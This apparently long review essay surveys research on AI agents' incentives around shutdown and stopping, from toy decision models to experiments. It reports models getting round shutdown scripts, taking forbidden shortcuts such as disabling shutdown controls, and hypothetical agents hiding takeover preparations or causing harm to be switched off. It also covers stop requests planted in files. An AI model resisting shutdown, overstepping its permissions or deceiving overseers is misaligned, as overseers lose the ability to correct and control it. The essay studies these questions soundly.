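Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether useful systems would be maximisers. A thermostat tends to keep a room at 68 degrees, but it doesn't take every opportunity to do so. A better one might also control the windows. A system far along the same spectrum would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees. Grace thinks many useful systems may be near the thermostat's end, and she calls these weak pseudo-agents. Such a system could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". Those rules wouldn't lead it to look for new ways to keep the house tidy, or to make itself more consistent.

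This bears on the worry that a lazy agent would correct its own laziness. The usual argument is that an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to correct them, and so moves towards maximising something. Grace gives an example of a correction that leaves the preferences inconsistent. An agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally, but its preferences still form a cycle. Grace suspects that such moves are rarer than real improvements but is not sure.

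Yudkowsky and Soares also expect companies to avoid lazy AI because persistent agents are more profitable. Grace replies that a maximiser is hard to use without damaging side effects, so customers should prefer something less extreme. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Both pressures seem real, and together they could produce agents that work tirelessly on an assigned task but do little outside it.

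### How long the quiet has to last

Grace adds that a maximiser has reason to transform the universe only if it cares enough about the distant future. Someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to improve their chess.

To see how much this matters, suppose the agent in the quiet room now values every quiet year at 1, the first disturbance ends the quiet for good, and the probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99 apply to each year separately. The table gives the total value of the quiet with and without the fortress, before subtracting any value lost in building it.

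| Discount factor per year | Do nothing | Fortify | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the first year counts) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.81 | 1.96 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 6.55 | 9.08 | 2.53 |
| 1 (all years count equally) | 19 | 99 | 80 |

An effort penalty of 1 stops the agents in the first two rows but not the others. A penalty that a designer tested on short tasks could therefore fail completely in an agent that cared about the long term.

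Patience also affects whether the agent will tolerate construction noise. If construction makes the first year noisy but does no lasting harm, the agent fortifies only when its discount factor is above about 0.82. Grace notes that people seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so demand for AI with very long-term goals may be limited. She accepts, though, that training could produce such goals by accident.

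An agent might also ignore small differences in probability. If it treats any two probabilities within 0.05 of each other as equal, it has no reason to prefer 0.99 to 0.95. But if the room has to stay quiet for 20 years, the probabilities become 0.82 with the fortress and 0.36 without it, and the agent can no longer ignore the difference. Indifference also gives it no reason to refuse if somebody offers to build the fortress.

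### When guarding attracts attention

Fortifying a room can also attract someone who notices the walls, investigates and ends the quiet. If the chance of this is above about 4%, the room is less likely to stay quiet if the agent fortifies it than if the agent does nothing, so the agent should do nothing even if fortifying takes no effort.

Cohen accepts a version of this point. An agent that did something alarming without taking over the world would probably get shut down, so a partial bid for security is a poor way to maximise long-term reward. Cohen also thinks an agent already almost certain of its reward would avoid actions it hadn't tried, such as taking apart its own computer, because something might go wrong.

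This restraint lasts only while people can detect and stop the agent. It also gives the agent a reason to hide its preparations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent planning to tamper with its reward might do its assigned work just to avoid suspicion until it takes over. Until then, it would look the same as an agent with no such plans.

Grace gives reasons to think the restraint could last a long time. Human power comes largely from shared knowledge and cooperation, so an AI somewhat cleverer than any one person would not automatically outmatch a society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. An AI might also lack money, allies or legal rights. These points count against Cohen's last two assumptions for moderately superhuman systems, but less so for a large population of AI systems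 working together.

Developers could also reduce the agent's reason to guard anything. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems what they want when that is easy to provide. If the developers soundproofed the room and raised the chance of quiet to 0.985, the agent's own fortress would add only 0.005 to that chance instead of 0.04. A fairly small effort or risk of detection would then be enough to deter the agent from building it. Redwood Research says avoiding unintended motivations should come first, with this approach as a supplement.

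### Which quiet goals stay quiet

The wording of the goal can matter more than any of these drawbacks. Suppose the agent wants to make no noise itself during the coming year, rather than wanting the room to be quiet. It can achieve this almost perfectly by sitting still. A passing lorry no longer counts as a failure, so walls add nothing, and building them would make noise. The goal becomes less safe if it covers the distant future, because the agent then has a reason to keep people away in case somebody reprograms it to be noisy.

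An agent that wants quiet most reliably acts quietly when its goal concerns its own behaviour over a short period, and when any disturbance it causes, including through helpers, counts against that goal. Its quiet conduct is least reliable when it wants some state of the world to last indefinitely, cares only about the probability of success and loses little by acting. Fear of detection is also an unreliable reason for an agent to stay quiet, because if it becomes more capable it may no longer need to be careful, even though its goal hasn't changed.

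## Agents whose goal is to be shut down

Unlike an agent that wants a quiet room, an agent that wants to stop running seems to have no need to worry about who might disturb it later, because once it succeeds it can take no further action and has nothing left to guard. Whether this is true depends on exactly what the agent wants and how it can get people to cooperate.

### A goal that ends with the agent

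Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI systems whose only final goal is their own shutdown. Such a system would be useless if it could switch itself off at once, so its designers would put obstacles in the way and remove them once it had done enough work. They might, for example, lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer to open it in return for completed tasks, which would make useful work an instrumental goal for the system.

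They claim three benefits for this design. One is that designers can define the goal and reward it. Human flourishing is hard to define, but "shutdown" could mean that the system's use of computing power falls below a threshold. A trainer can then reward an agent whenever it presses a shutdown button. The same goal also suits any task, from making paperclips to managing a business.

A shutdown goal also limits what Goldstein and Robinson call entrenchment, an agent's efforts to make doubly sure that its goal is met, as when Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its paperclips. An agent can't do this after it has shut down, so any entrenchment has to come beforehand. They add that an agent can wrongly believe it has made a thousand paperclips, but perhaps cannot wrongly believe it has ceased to exist, since Descartes argued that anything that thinks can be certain of its own existence. That seems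 right for the end of the current run, but it doesn't let the agent be certain that it will stay off.

An agent might still want to disempower people first if it worried that its first attempt to shut down would fail and that they would prevent a second. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might block the takeover too, so trying to shut down directly is more reliable. If the button works 99% of the time and a failed takeover would permanently end the agent's access to it, the takeover would have to be more than 99% likely to succeed to be the better option.

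The goal also works as a tripwire. Designers can ensure that a dangerous ability, such as hacking, lets the system reach the shutdown button. A system that develops the ability then shuts itself down instead of using it against people.

### Misbehaving in order to be switched off

The best-known objection predates the proposal and comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which studied agents that cooperate when their programmers try to correct them. In its model, an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent values ordinary work if nobody presses the button and shutting down if somebody does. The paper proves that the agent will accept some loss to make a press less likely if it values shutdown too little, or more likely if it values shutdown too much.

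Suppose programmers will press an agent's shutdown button with probability 0.5. The agent values its work at 10 and shutting down after a press at c, so leaving the programmers alone is worth 5 + 0.5c to it. It can manipulate them to lower the probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but the distraction reduces the value of its work to 9. The agent will then discourage a press if c is below 7.75 and encourage one if c is above 10.25.

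An agent that wants only to shut down is an extreme case of a high c. If it can't reach the shutdown button itself, it has to persuade someone else to press it. People install such buttons to stop systems that behave badly, so Soares and colleagues warn that the agent might do harm on purpose to get shut down.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers can learn from this kind of failure. If a system that should produce cute animal pictures starts producing disturbing ones to get itself switched off, the developers lose that system but know what to change in the next. They could also answer misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, which leaves the system partly running but with too little computing power to manipulate anyone. Doing its assigned task would then be the better way for the system to get itself shut down.

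A slow shutdown deters misbehavior only if the agent is impatient. Suppose immediate shutdown is worth 1 to the agent, and each day of waiting reduces that value by 10%. If finishing its work takes five days and misbehaving gets it switched off in two, working is worth 0.59 and misbehaving 0.81. If misbehaving instead leads to a shutdown that takes 20 days, it is worth only 0.12, so the agent works. An agent that didn't mind waiting would value shutdown equally in all three cases, and would choose whichever option was most certain to lead to it.

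The reply is also more convincing when a system alarms people with disturbing pictures than when its quickest way to alarm them is to cause a serious accident. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that it might be impossible to design suitable obstacles for a superintelligent agent. Their fallback is to use shutdown-seeking systems only to test the development process, then give the finished systems other goals. This avoids manipulation by the finished systems but gives up the tripwire.

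### Shutdown first, useful work second

In Conitzer's design, an agent's first goal is to be shut down and its second is to do useful work. An agent too weak to reach its shutdown button therefore does the work as well as it can. Developers can still make the second goal as safe as they know how.

Many of Conitzer's own objections concern other motives that might interfere with the goal of shutting down. A system trained to complete every objective it receives might delay its shutdown to finish the secondary work, perhaps making major changes to the world along the way. A very capable system might start to care about something else, such as its own survival. It might also spend all its time looking for a way to shut down, although Conitzer expects that designers could make giving up the better choice after a short search. If a system found a way to shut down after years of service, people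 might already depend on it.

Conitzer also states an informal theorem, according to which developers will never create a dangerous AI if four assumptions hold. The theorem describes an AI by a list of capability levels. For every dangerous list, it assumes that there is a lower list, with a lower level of every capability, that meets these conditions:

| Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|
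| An AI at the lower levels, or anywhere above them, can reach the button | A dangerous ability that the designers did not anticipate |
| Developers will test an AI between the lower levels and the dangerous ones before trying anything stronger | A sudden jump in capability |
| That AI will press the button immediately | An AI that delays or pursues a different goal |
| Developers will then stop creating stronger AIs | Developers who carry on after a shutdown |

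The proof supposes that developers create a dangerous AI. They would already have tested a weaker one that could reach the shutdown button. That AI would have pressed it, and the developers would have stopped there, so they would never have created the dangerous one.

Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and uses them to show how much has to go right. Only one concerns what the agent wants. The assumption that developers will stop looks especially fragile, because a shutdown takes away a valuable product, and they could get it back by making the button harder to reach. Doing this repeatedly would also select for systems that no longer tried to press the button.

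### Three wordings of the goal

"Shutdown" is harder to define than it sounds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a shutdown signal while constructing a building. Letting go of its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling everything could keep parts of the agent running for days.

Designers also have to decide whether the agent should want to end its present run, never run again, or press a particular button. The table shows which outcomes would satisfy each goal.

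| Outcome | End this run | Never run again | Press the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent presses the button and stops, and people restart it the next day | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent disconnects the button, presses it and keeps running | No | No | Yes |
| The agent blows up the building, along with every copy of itself | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent frightens people into deleting it for good | Yes | Yes | No |

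An agent that wants to end its present run has the least reason to care about what happens afterwards, since a restart does not undo its success. But Goldstein and Robinson warn that training might instead produce an agent that wants to shut down as many times as possible and would therefore need people to keep restarting it. An agent with a second goal, such as making paperclips, might also set up defences before a temporary shutdown so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off. The same could happen with Conitzer's ranked goals if the agent used the second goal to choose between ways of shutting down.

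An agent that wants never to run again also faces the problem of the quiet room, because anyone with a copy of it could restart it at any time. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that such an agent may have less reason to entrench itself than one that expects to wake up. It has no future activity to protect, but it does have a reason to make sure it stays shut down, by erasing copies and perhaps by disabling anyone who could rebuild it. Goldstein and Robinson also mention an agent that regards every copy of itself, and every similar system, as part of itself. Such an agent might try to destroy the whole world to be sure that all of those systems were gone.

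Whether an agent that wants to be shut down resorts to sabotage also depends on how people would respond. Suppose an agent that shuts down quietly has a 5% chance of being restarted, and an attempt to make restarts impossible has a 60% chance of success. If people would respond to a failed attempt by keeping the agent running for study, shutting down quietly is better, because it gives the agent a 95% chance of staying off rather than 60%. If they would delete it for good, sabotage is better, because the agent stays off even if the attempt fails. Goldstein and Robinson point out that people who notice a takeover attempt can simply let the agent shut down. This would end the immediate danger, but an agent that expected this response would have less reason to avoid attempting a takeover.

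Giving an agent the goal of pressing the button avoids the trouble with restarts but doesn't guarantee that the agent stops. Conitzer notes that an agent still running after a press might gather resources to make sure it had pressed the button, or press it over and over. He suggests combining the goals, so that the agent wants to press the button and thereby shut down. In the table, only pressing a working button and stopping would satisfy this combined goal. The agent could still threaten people to get to the button.

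An explosion counts as success under the first two wordings because neither limits how the agent gets shut down. Conitzer would ask for a quick and graceful shutdown that hardly affects anything else, but this requires defining "hardly affects", which is the same problem researchers try to solve with penalties for side effects.

An agent might even delay its own shutdown to help other systems shut down. Suppose two identical systems each have a 50% chance of finding the shutdown button alone, and either could let the other out before pressing it. If both would help, each has a 75% chance of shutting down. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent should treat its own decision as evidence of what similar agents will decide, so it may have a reason to help. Causal decision theory, which considers only an action's effects, gives it no reason to help, because letting the other system out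 does not help the agent get out. Conitzer suggests that specifying shutdown "without outside help from other AIs" might remove the incentive.

### Having no preference about when to stop

If wanting to stop and wanting to continue both cause problems, an obvious alternative is an agent that is indifferent between them. In the earlier example, a designer could set the value of shutdown at 10, the same as the value of the work, and the agent would not interfere with its programmers.

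This balance is easily upset. If manipulating the programmers reduces the value of the work by 0.1 instead of 1, the agent leaves them alone only when c is between about 9.78 and 10.03. And if good luck raises the value of the work from 10 to 50, the agent will resist shutdown again.

Soares and colleagues examined a correction, based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, that keeps the agent's expected value the same whether or not the button is pressed, even as circumstances change. It removes the incentives in the example but creates others, because the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches, its expected value is 5. If it builds a small mechanical arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent calculates a value of 10. It therefore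 arranges to be shut down whenever the news is bad. It also won't accept even a slight inconvenience to ensure that machines it builds obey the button.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) drops the theorems' assumption that preferences are complete. Given any two options, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or values both exactly equally. Exact ties are rare. Suppose such an agent's work can score any whole number from 0 to 10, the agent prefers higher scores, and its run can be short or long. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so at most 11 of the 121 possible pairs of a short run and a long run are ties. In every other pair, the agent prefers one of the lengths and may try to bring it about.

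Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a short run that scores 7 to a short run that scores 5, but has no preference between either of them and any long run. Similarly, a person torn between two careers will often still be torn after one offers slightly better pay, but for the agent, no improvement is large enough to create a preference between runs of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

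An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be alarming, but in practice an agent can seldom choose exactly how long it runs. Several lengths usually remain possible whatever it does, and it can only make some of them more likely. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent that would choose at random between lengths is neutral, meaning roughly that it never accepts worse results at each length in order to change how likely the lengths are.

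Suppose an agent is summarising a legal case. It has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, when its summary would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, when the summary would score 9. It could spend time on a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75% but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent doesn't write it, because the summary would score lower at either shutdown time.

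Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which says that whether or not you go to jail, you will be better off if you haven't paid. The argument ignores that paying affects whether you go to jail, just as the neutral agent ignores its effect on how long it runs. If a flat battery counted as a shutdown, a neutral robot would not go out of its way to recharge. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful, but no one has tested this directly in experiments.

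### Training agents to vary their choice

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward that teaches agents to choose lengths at random. The agent attempts the same small task many times without remembering its earlier attempts. Its reward for attempt i is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × s/m

where s is its score, m is the best possible score for the length it chose, k is the number of lengths available, n is the number of earlier attempts with that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by m means that a longer run earns no extra reward for offering more points. The power of λ lowers the reward for any length that the agent has chosen more than its fair share of times.

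Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and three of the first four attempts were short. On the fifth attempt, the formula multiplies the reward by 0.9 for a short run and by 1.11 for a long one. An agent that always chose the same length would get about a fifth of the usual reward on its thirty-second attempt. The agent doesn't remember its choices, so it can't deliberately alternate and does best by picking each length with equal probability.

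In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used this reward on neural networks that collect coins in small grids, and on language models. They scored how evenly each agent chose between lengths, from 0 to 1. The coin collectors scored 0 with an ordinary reward and 0.75 or 0.77 with the new one, depending on the learning algorithm. In unfamiliar grids, the coin collectors given the new reward also collected about 74% of the best possible total for the length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. The researchers suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from relying too heavily on details of the training grids.

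The language models answered written questions about when to be shut down and how well to work. In October 2026, the researchers announced that the order of the options had partly caused their original results. One of those results was a fall from 62% to 30% in one model's probability of influencing its shutdown. They reran the experiment on four larger models. According to the revised *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, models trained with the new reward scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for how evenly they chose between shutdown times, where perfectly random choice would score about 0.90. Models trained with an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06. Both groups nearly always chose the better work for a given shutdown time.

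The harder test used questions like the one about the legal case, which did not appear in training. The table shows how often the models accepted lower scores at each length to run longer. In the small-gain version, this raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, new reward | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
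| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

A fully neutral agent would score zero throughout, so the neutrality training moved the models towards neutrality but left them far from it. Running longer always raised the expected score, so the high figures for ordinary training are not evidence of a wish to survive. The neutrality training also did more than make the answers random, because the figures for Qwen3-14B and Granite fell below 50%, whereas random answers would only have moved them towards 50%. When running longer improved the score at one length without lowering it at the other, the models still chose it at least 95% of the time.

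Even if an agent is neutral about how long it runs, the agents it creates may not be. In the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a co-author concedes that a neutral agent would create helpers if that seemed worthwhile for every possible length of its run. The co-author replies that exact copies would also be neutral, and that an agent building a different kind of helper would itself have to get the helper to do what it wanted. Goldstein and Robinson similarly expect a shutdown-seeking agent to worry about unsafe helpers and to build ones that also seek shutdown. An agent that wanted only to end its own run would have less reason to worry, since it would be gone before most of the trouble started.

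## Whether language-model agents prefer to stop

Cullen and colleagues trained language models to care less about how long they run, with partial success. Most models receive no such training, but their ordinary training can still favour stopping, for instance when a trainer penalises long answers. Many models do stop work well before they have to. That doesn't settle whether they prefer to stop, because an agent can stop for at least four reasons:

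- Obedience: somebody told it to stop.
- Task completion: it judges that the work is done.
- Aversion: it avoids the situation it is in, such as an abusive conversation.
- A wish to end: it prefers not to be running, whatever the situation.

Only a wish to end resembles the goal that Goldstein and Robinson would give an agent.

### Whether training produces a desire for reward

A trainer who rewards stopping might get a model that stops out of habit, one that stops to get the reward, or one that has stopping as its goal. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that habits are the usual result. Reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions came before it, so a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin gets better at noticing rubbish and picking it up. Training has not taught it to act on thoughts about reward, so it has no reason to grab the button that delivers the reward.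 Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task unrewarded.

Turner's argument covers algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary reasoning about means. Varied training may also favour reward-seeking, because thoughts about reward can be strengthened on any task, while a habit such as picking up rubbish can be strengthened only on tasks that involve rubbish. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out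 very unlikely.

Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* argues that a model is exploiting a badly specified task when it writes the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem, and that this doesn't show the model values the reward signal. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead a model towards tampering with its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already understand the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins.

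In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the company's leadership wants honesty, and the other read the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

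The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. Earlier in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. Late in training, the gap had widened to 87% versus 9%.

This is good evidence that the late model adjusted its behaviour to suit the grader. It doesn't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because breaking the promise also completed the task. It also doesn't show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave that distinction out of their measure.

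Researchers could test stopping the same way, by teaching one copy of the model that graders reward short runs and the other that they reward long ones. If the first copy stopped much earlier, the model would be stopping for the grader's approval, and changing its beliefs about what graders reward would probably be enough to keep it working.

### How to recognise a preference for stopping

Suppose a trainer penalised a model for every extra step, and the model now ends its tasks early. This alone doesn't show that the model prefers to stop. A model with a real preference for stopping should also stop early in new settings, when stopping has a downside, and after the reward for stopping is removed. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation for the early stopping.

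| Test | Habit | Reward-seeking | Preference for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model meets a new task with an unfamiliar way to stop | Probably carries on | Stops if it expects a reward for stopping | Stops |
| Stopping means giving up something else that the model pursues | Stops or carries on, whatever the size of the loss | Stops only if stopping still earns the most reward | Stops unless the loss is large |
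| The model learns that nobody rewards stopping any more | Still stops | Carries on | Still stops |

The last test can't distinguish a habit from a preference. *Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent no longer learns after its training ends. Its habits therefore remain even if the penalty that created them is gone.

A test in which the model gives up points by stopping can measure how strongly it prefers to stop. Suppose it can either stop at once or continue and gain 1, 5 or 20 points towards a goal it normally works for. If it stops when that means giving up 1 or 5 points but continues for 20, stopping is worth between 5 and 20 points to it. If it stops no matter how many points it would give up, the behaviour may just be a reflex.

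Broad tendencies can carry over to new settings, though simple habits are less likely to. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to exploit its opponent, and it also became more selfish in unrelated tests, including one in which a player decides how to divide a sum of money.

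The effects of penalties might generalize in a similar way. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, researchers trained several models in a maze with no obvious meaning and extracted the internal pattern associated with punished routes. When they added this pattern to a model's activity on unrelated tasks, the model gave more negative reports about itself. Training with penalties could perhaps produce a general aversion in this way, although a model may represent things as going badly without choosing to stop.

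A preference should also stay the same when researchers present the options differently. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, altered a small model's internal activity to make it choose shutdown over staying on. This changed the model's answer in four test scenarios, but in each one, only for one order of the two options.

### Agents that hand in their work and leave

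Agents often stop with most of their time unused. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 665 runs in which seven models worked on research-engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The agent chose to stop in 66% of the runs, after a median of 32% of the time allowed. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped earliest, after a median of 21%.

More work would often have raised the scores of runs that ended early. The researchers compared each of these runs with others by the same model on the same task that had similar scores at that moment but continued. The runs that continued gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on average.

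The agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. The last submission before stopping was a new best only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for other submissions in the same runs. In 87% of the cases where an agent stopped by choice, it claimed in its final message that the task was complete. Only 3% of these messages mentioned time, and agents checked the clock in only about 10% of all runs.

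This looks like poor judgement about whether a task is complete. The current score did not predict stopping, whereas agents that found failure aversive would presumably have left sooner when their scores were low. The agents also saved work for grading about nine times per run on average. An agent that wanted to end might submit something as a way out, but it would have little reason to wait.

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) found other kinds of early stopping when it asked models to build complete software projects in 104 tasks. Qwen3-Thinking declared the work finished within 100 turns in 49% of tasks. GPT-5 did so in only 13%, but in 84.5% of tasks it never declared the work finished, because it tended to halt and ask the user whether to proceed. Claude Sonnet 4 never stopped early and failed to finish only 1.9% of the tasks.

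Waiting for the user makes sense in a conversation, but it leaves an unattended agent idle. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that stopped a research task after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had proposed a hypothesis but run no experiments, and it ended with "Ready for your next instruction." That message fits a system trained to take turns with a user better than one that wants to end.

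Agents can also continue for too long. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists both premature termination and "termination miss", in which an agent has given its final answer but keeps reasoning or using tools. Poor judgement about when a task is over could explain both failures, but a general tendency to stop could explain only premature termination.

### Agents told to stop in the middle of a task

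The best-known evidence of resistance to shutdown comes from an experiment, described by Thorstad, in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the script and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

An instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its resistance to 2%. Thorstad warns against inferring much about catastrophes from one task in which the models did no significant harm, particularly since the remaining resistance came largely from one model.

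Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) ran a similar experiment, reported in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, and concluded that ambiguous instructions could explain the resistance. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately took the step that would shut it down. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of runs under the original instructions and in 84% when they added a warning to allow shutdown. When they also explained that shutdown took precedence over the maths and how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied in every run when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one.

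The researchers also tried sending the shutdown request after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini again complied every time, as did o3 and o4-mini, even with the original, less explicit instructions. This favours task completion as the explanation, because a model that valued survival for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after the task as during it. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment could miss a mild preference for survival and that the models may not have believed the threat was real. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply with the original instructions, it considered in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

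A commenter on the post objected that the models had still reasoned that staying on would help them finish their task, as instrumental convergence predicts, and that clear instructions had merely outweighed this reasoning. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish an assigned task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation learned in training. The commenter saw no real difference, since a more capable agent could apply the same reasoning to many more tasks. That may be a good reason to worry about future systems, but on both accounts the models treated staying on as a means to something else.

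*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested shutdown in a much wider range of situations. Each test took one of 150 records of software work and inserted one of six stop messages at one of ten points. Seven models responded to every version, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the message came from an authorised operator.

The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests based on fixing software bugs, 3.6% of tests based on command-line tasks and 1.4% of tests based on real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, at 11.7% on the command-line tasks. Some of these failures look more like mistakes than refusals. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing shutdown.

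In other responses, the models put the task first. When told that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The models complied most often when told that the task itself had been cancelled, as one would expect if they were continuing to work to finish it. But in earlier runs without the signature check, a manager's order to halt produced the fewest failures, so the evidence from the messages' wording is mixed.

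In those earlier runs, compliance also depended heavily on where a message appeared to come from. When the agents had no way to check the source, Qwen's non-compliance on the command-line tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. The researchers also planted unauthorised stop requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. The models that most readily obeyed genuine requests were also the most likely to obey these false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, Grok 4.6 for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none.

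Gemini may stop readily only because it accepts weak evidence that its work is over. A wish to stop is another possible explanation, especially since Gemini 3.1 Pro was also among the earliest to quit in the study by Zheng and colleagues. Tests of this kind can detect reluctance to stop much better than eagerness, because an agent would comply with every genuine request to stop whether it was perfectly obedient, didn't care whether it ran or wished to end. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to tell the agent to continue while leaving it an easy way to stop.

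*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often models took forbidden shortcuts, such as disabling shutdown controls to save a training run or taking computing credits from another team. Ten models attempted eight versions of each of seven tasks, three times per version, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those.

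Blocking the legitimate way to finish a task raised the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This again suggests that the models took shortcuts mainly when they needed them to finish. The result also makes it harder to describe the Gemini family as simply inclined to stop, although the studies may have used different versions.

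METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) points to a related motive on a larger scale. The OpenAI agents that joined an attack on another company during an evaluation seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Models that leave conversations

Conversations provide better evidence of aversion, because a model can leave without being told to. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) tested three openly available models on real conversations between people and chatbots. A model could leave by calling a tool, writing a set phrase, or answering an inserted question about whether it wanted to leave.

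The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. These figures are probably too high, because models tended to leave more often when a different model had written the earlier replies, which could have inflated the rates up to fourfold, and because the inserted question had a false-positive rate of 22%. After adjusting for both, the researchers estimated that the models would leave 0.06% to 7% of real conversations.

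The researchers examined 8,319 conversations that one model had left. Many involved harmful requests, abuse or disgusting material. In others, the user insisted on playing the assistant or had corrected the model's mistake. The models could have left any conversation but stayed in most, which fits an aversion to particular situations better than a general wish to stop.

Leaving was also partly separate from refusing. In up to 13% of the real conversations, a model left without refusing the request. With "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, refusals generally fell but exits rose. In one set of tests, the rate of leaving without refusing rose from at most 2% to as much as 34%.

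A few models left often, almost regardless of what they were given. They come closest to showing a general wish to end, but they may have been responding to the wording of the offer, since their rates of leaving varied with it. Leaving also had no stated penalty, so the results show little about how much any model would give up to leave.

When developers tell a model when to leave, it leaves partly because it is following instructions. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending conversations, but told it to use the tool only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested twelve models on 144 risky tasks and found that prompting them to quit when appropriate made them safer with little loss of helpfulness. An agent that follows such a prompt may be judging risk well without having any preference about whether it keeps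 running.

### Conversations that fade into silence

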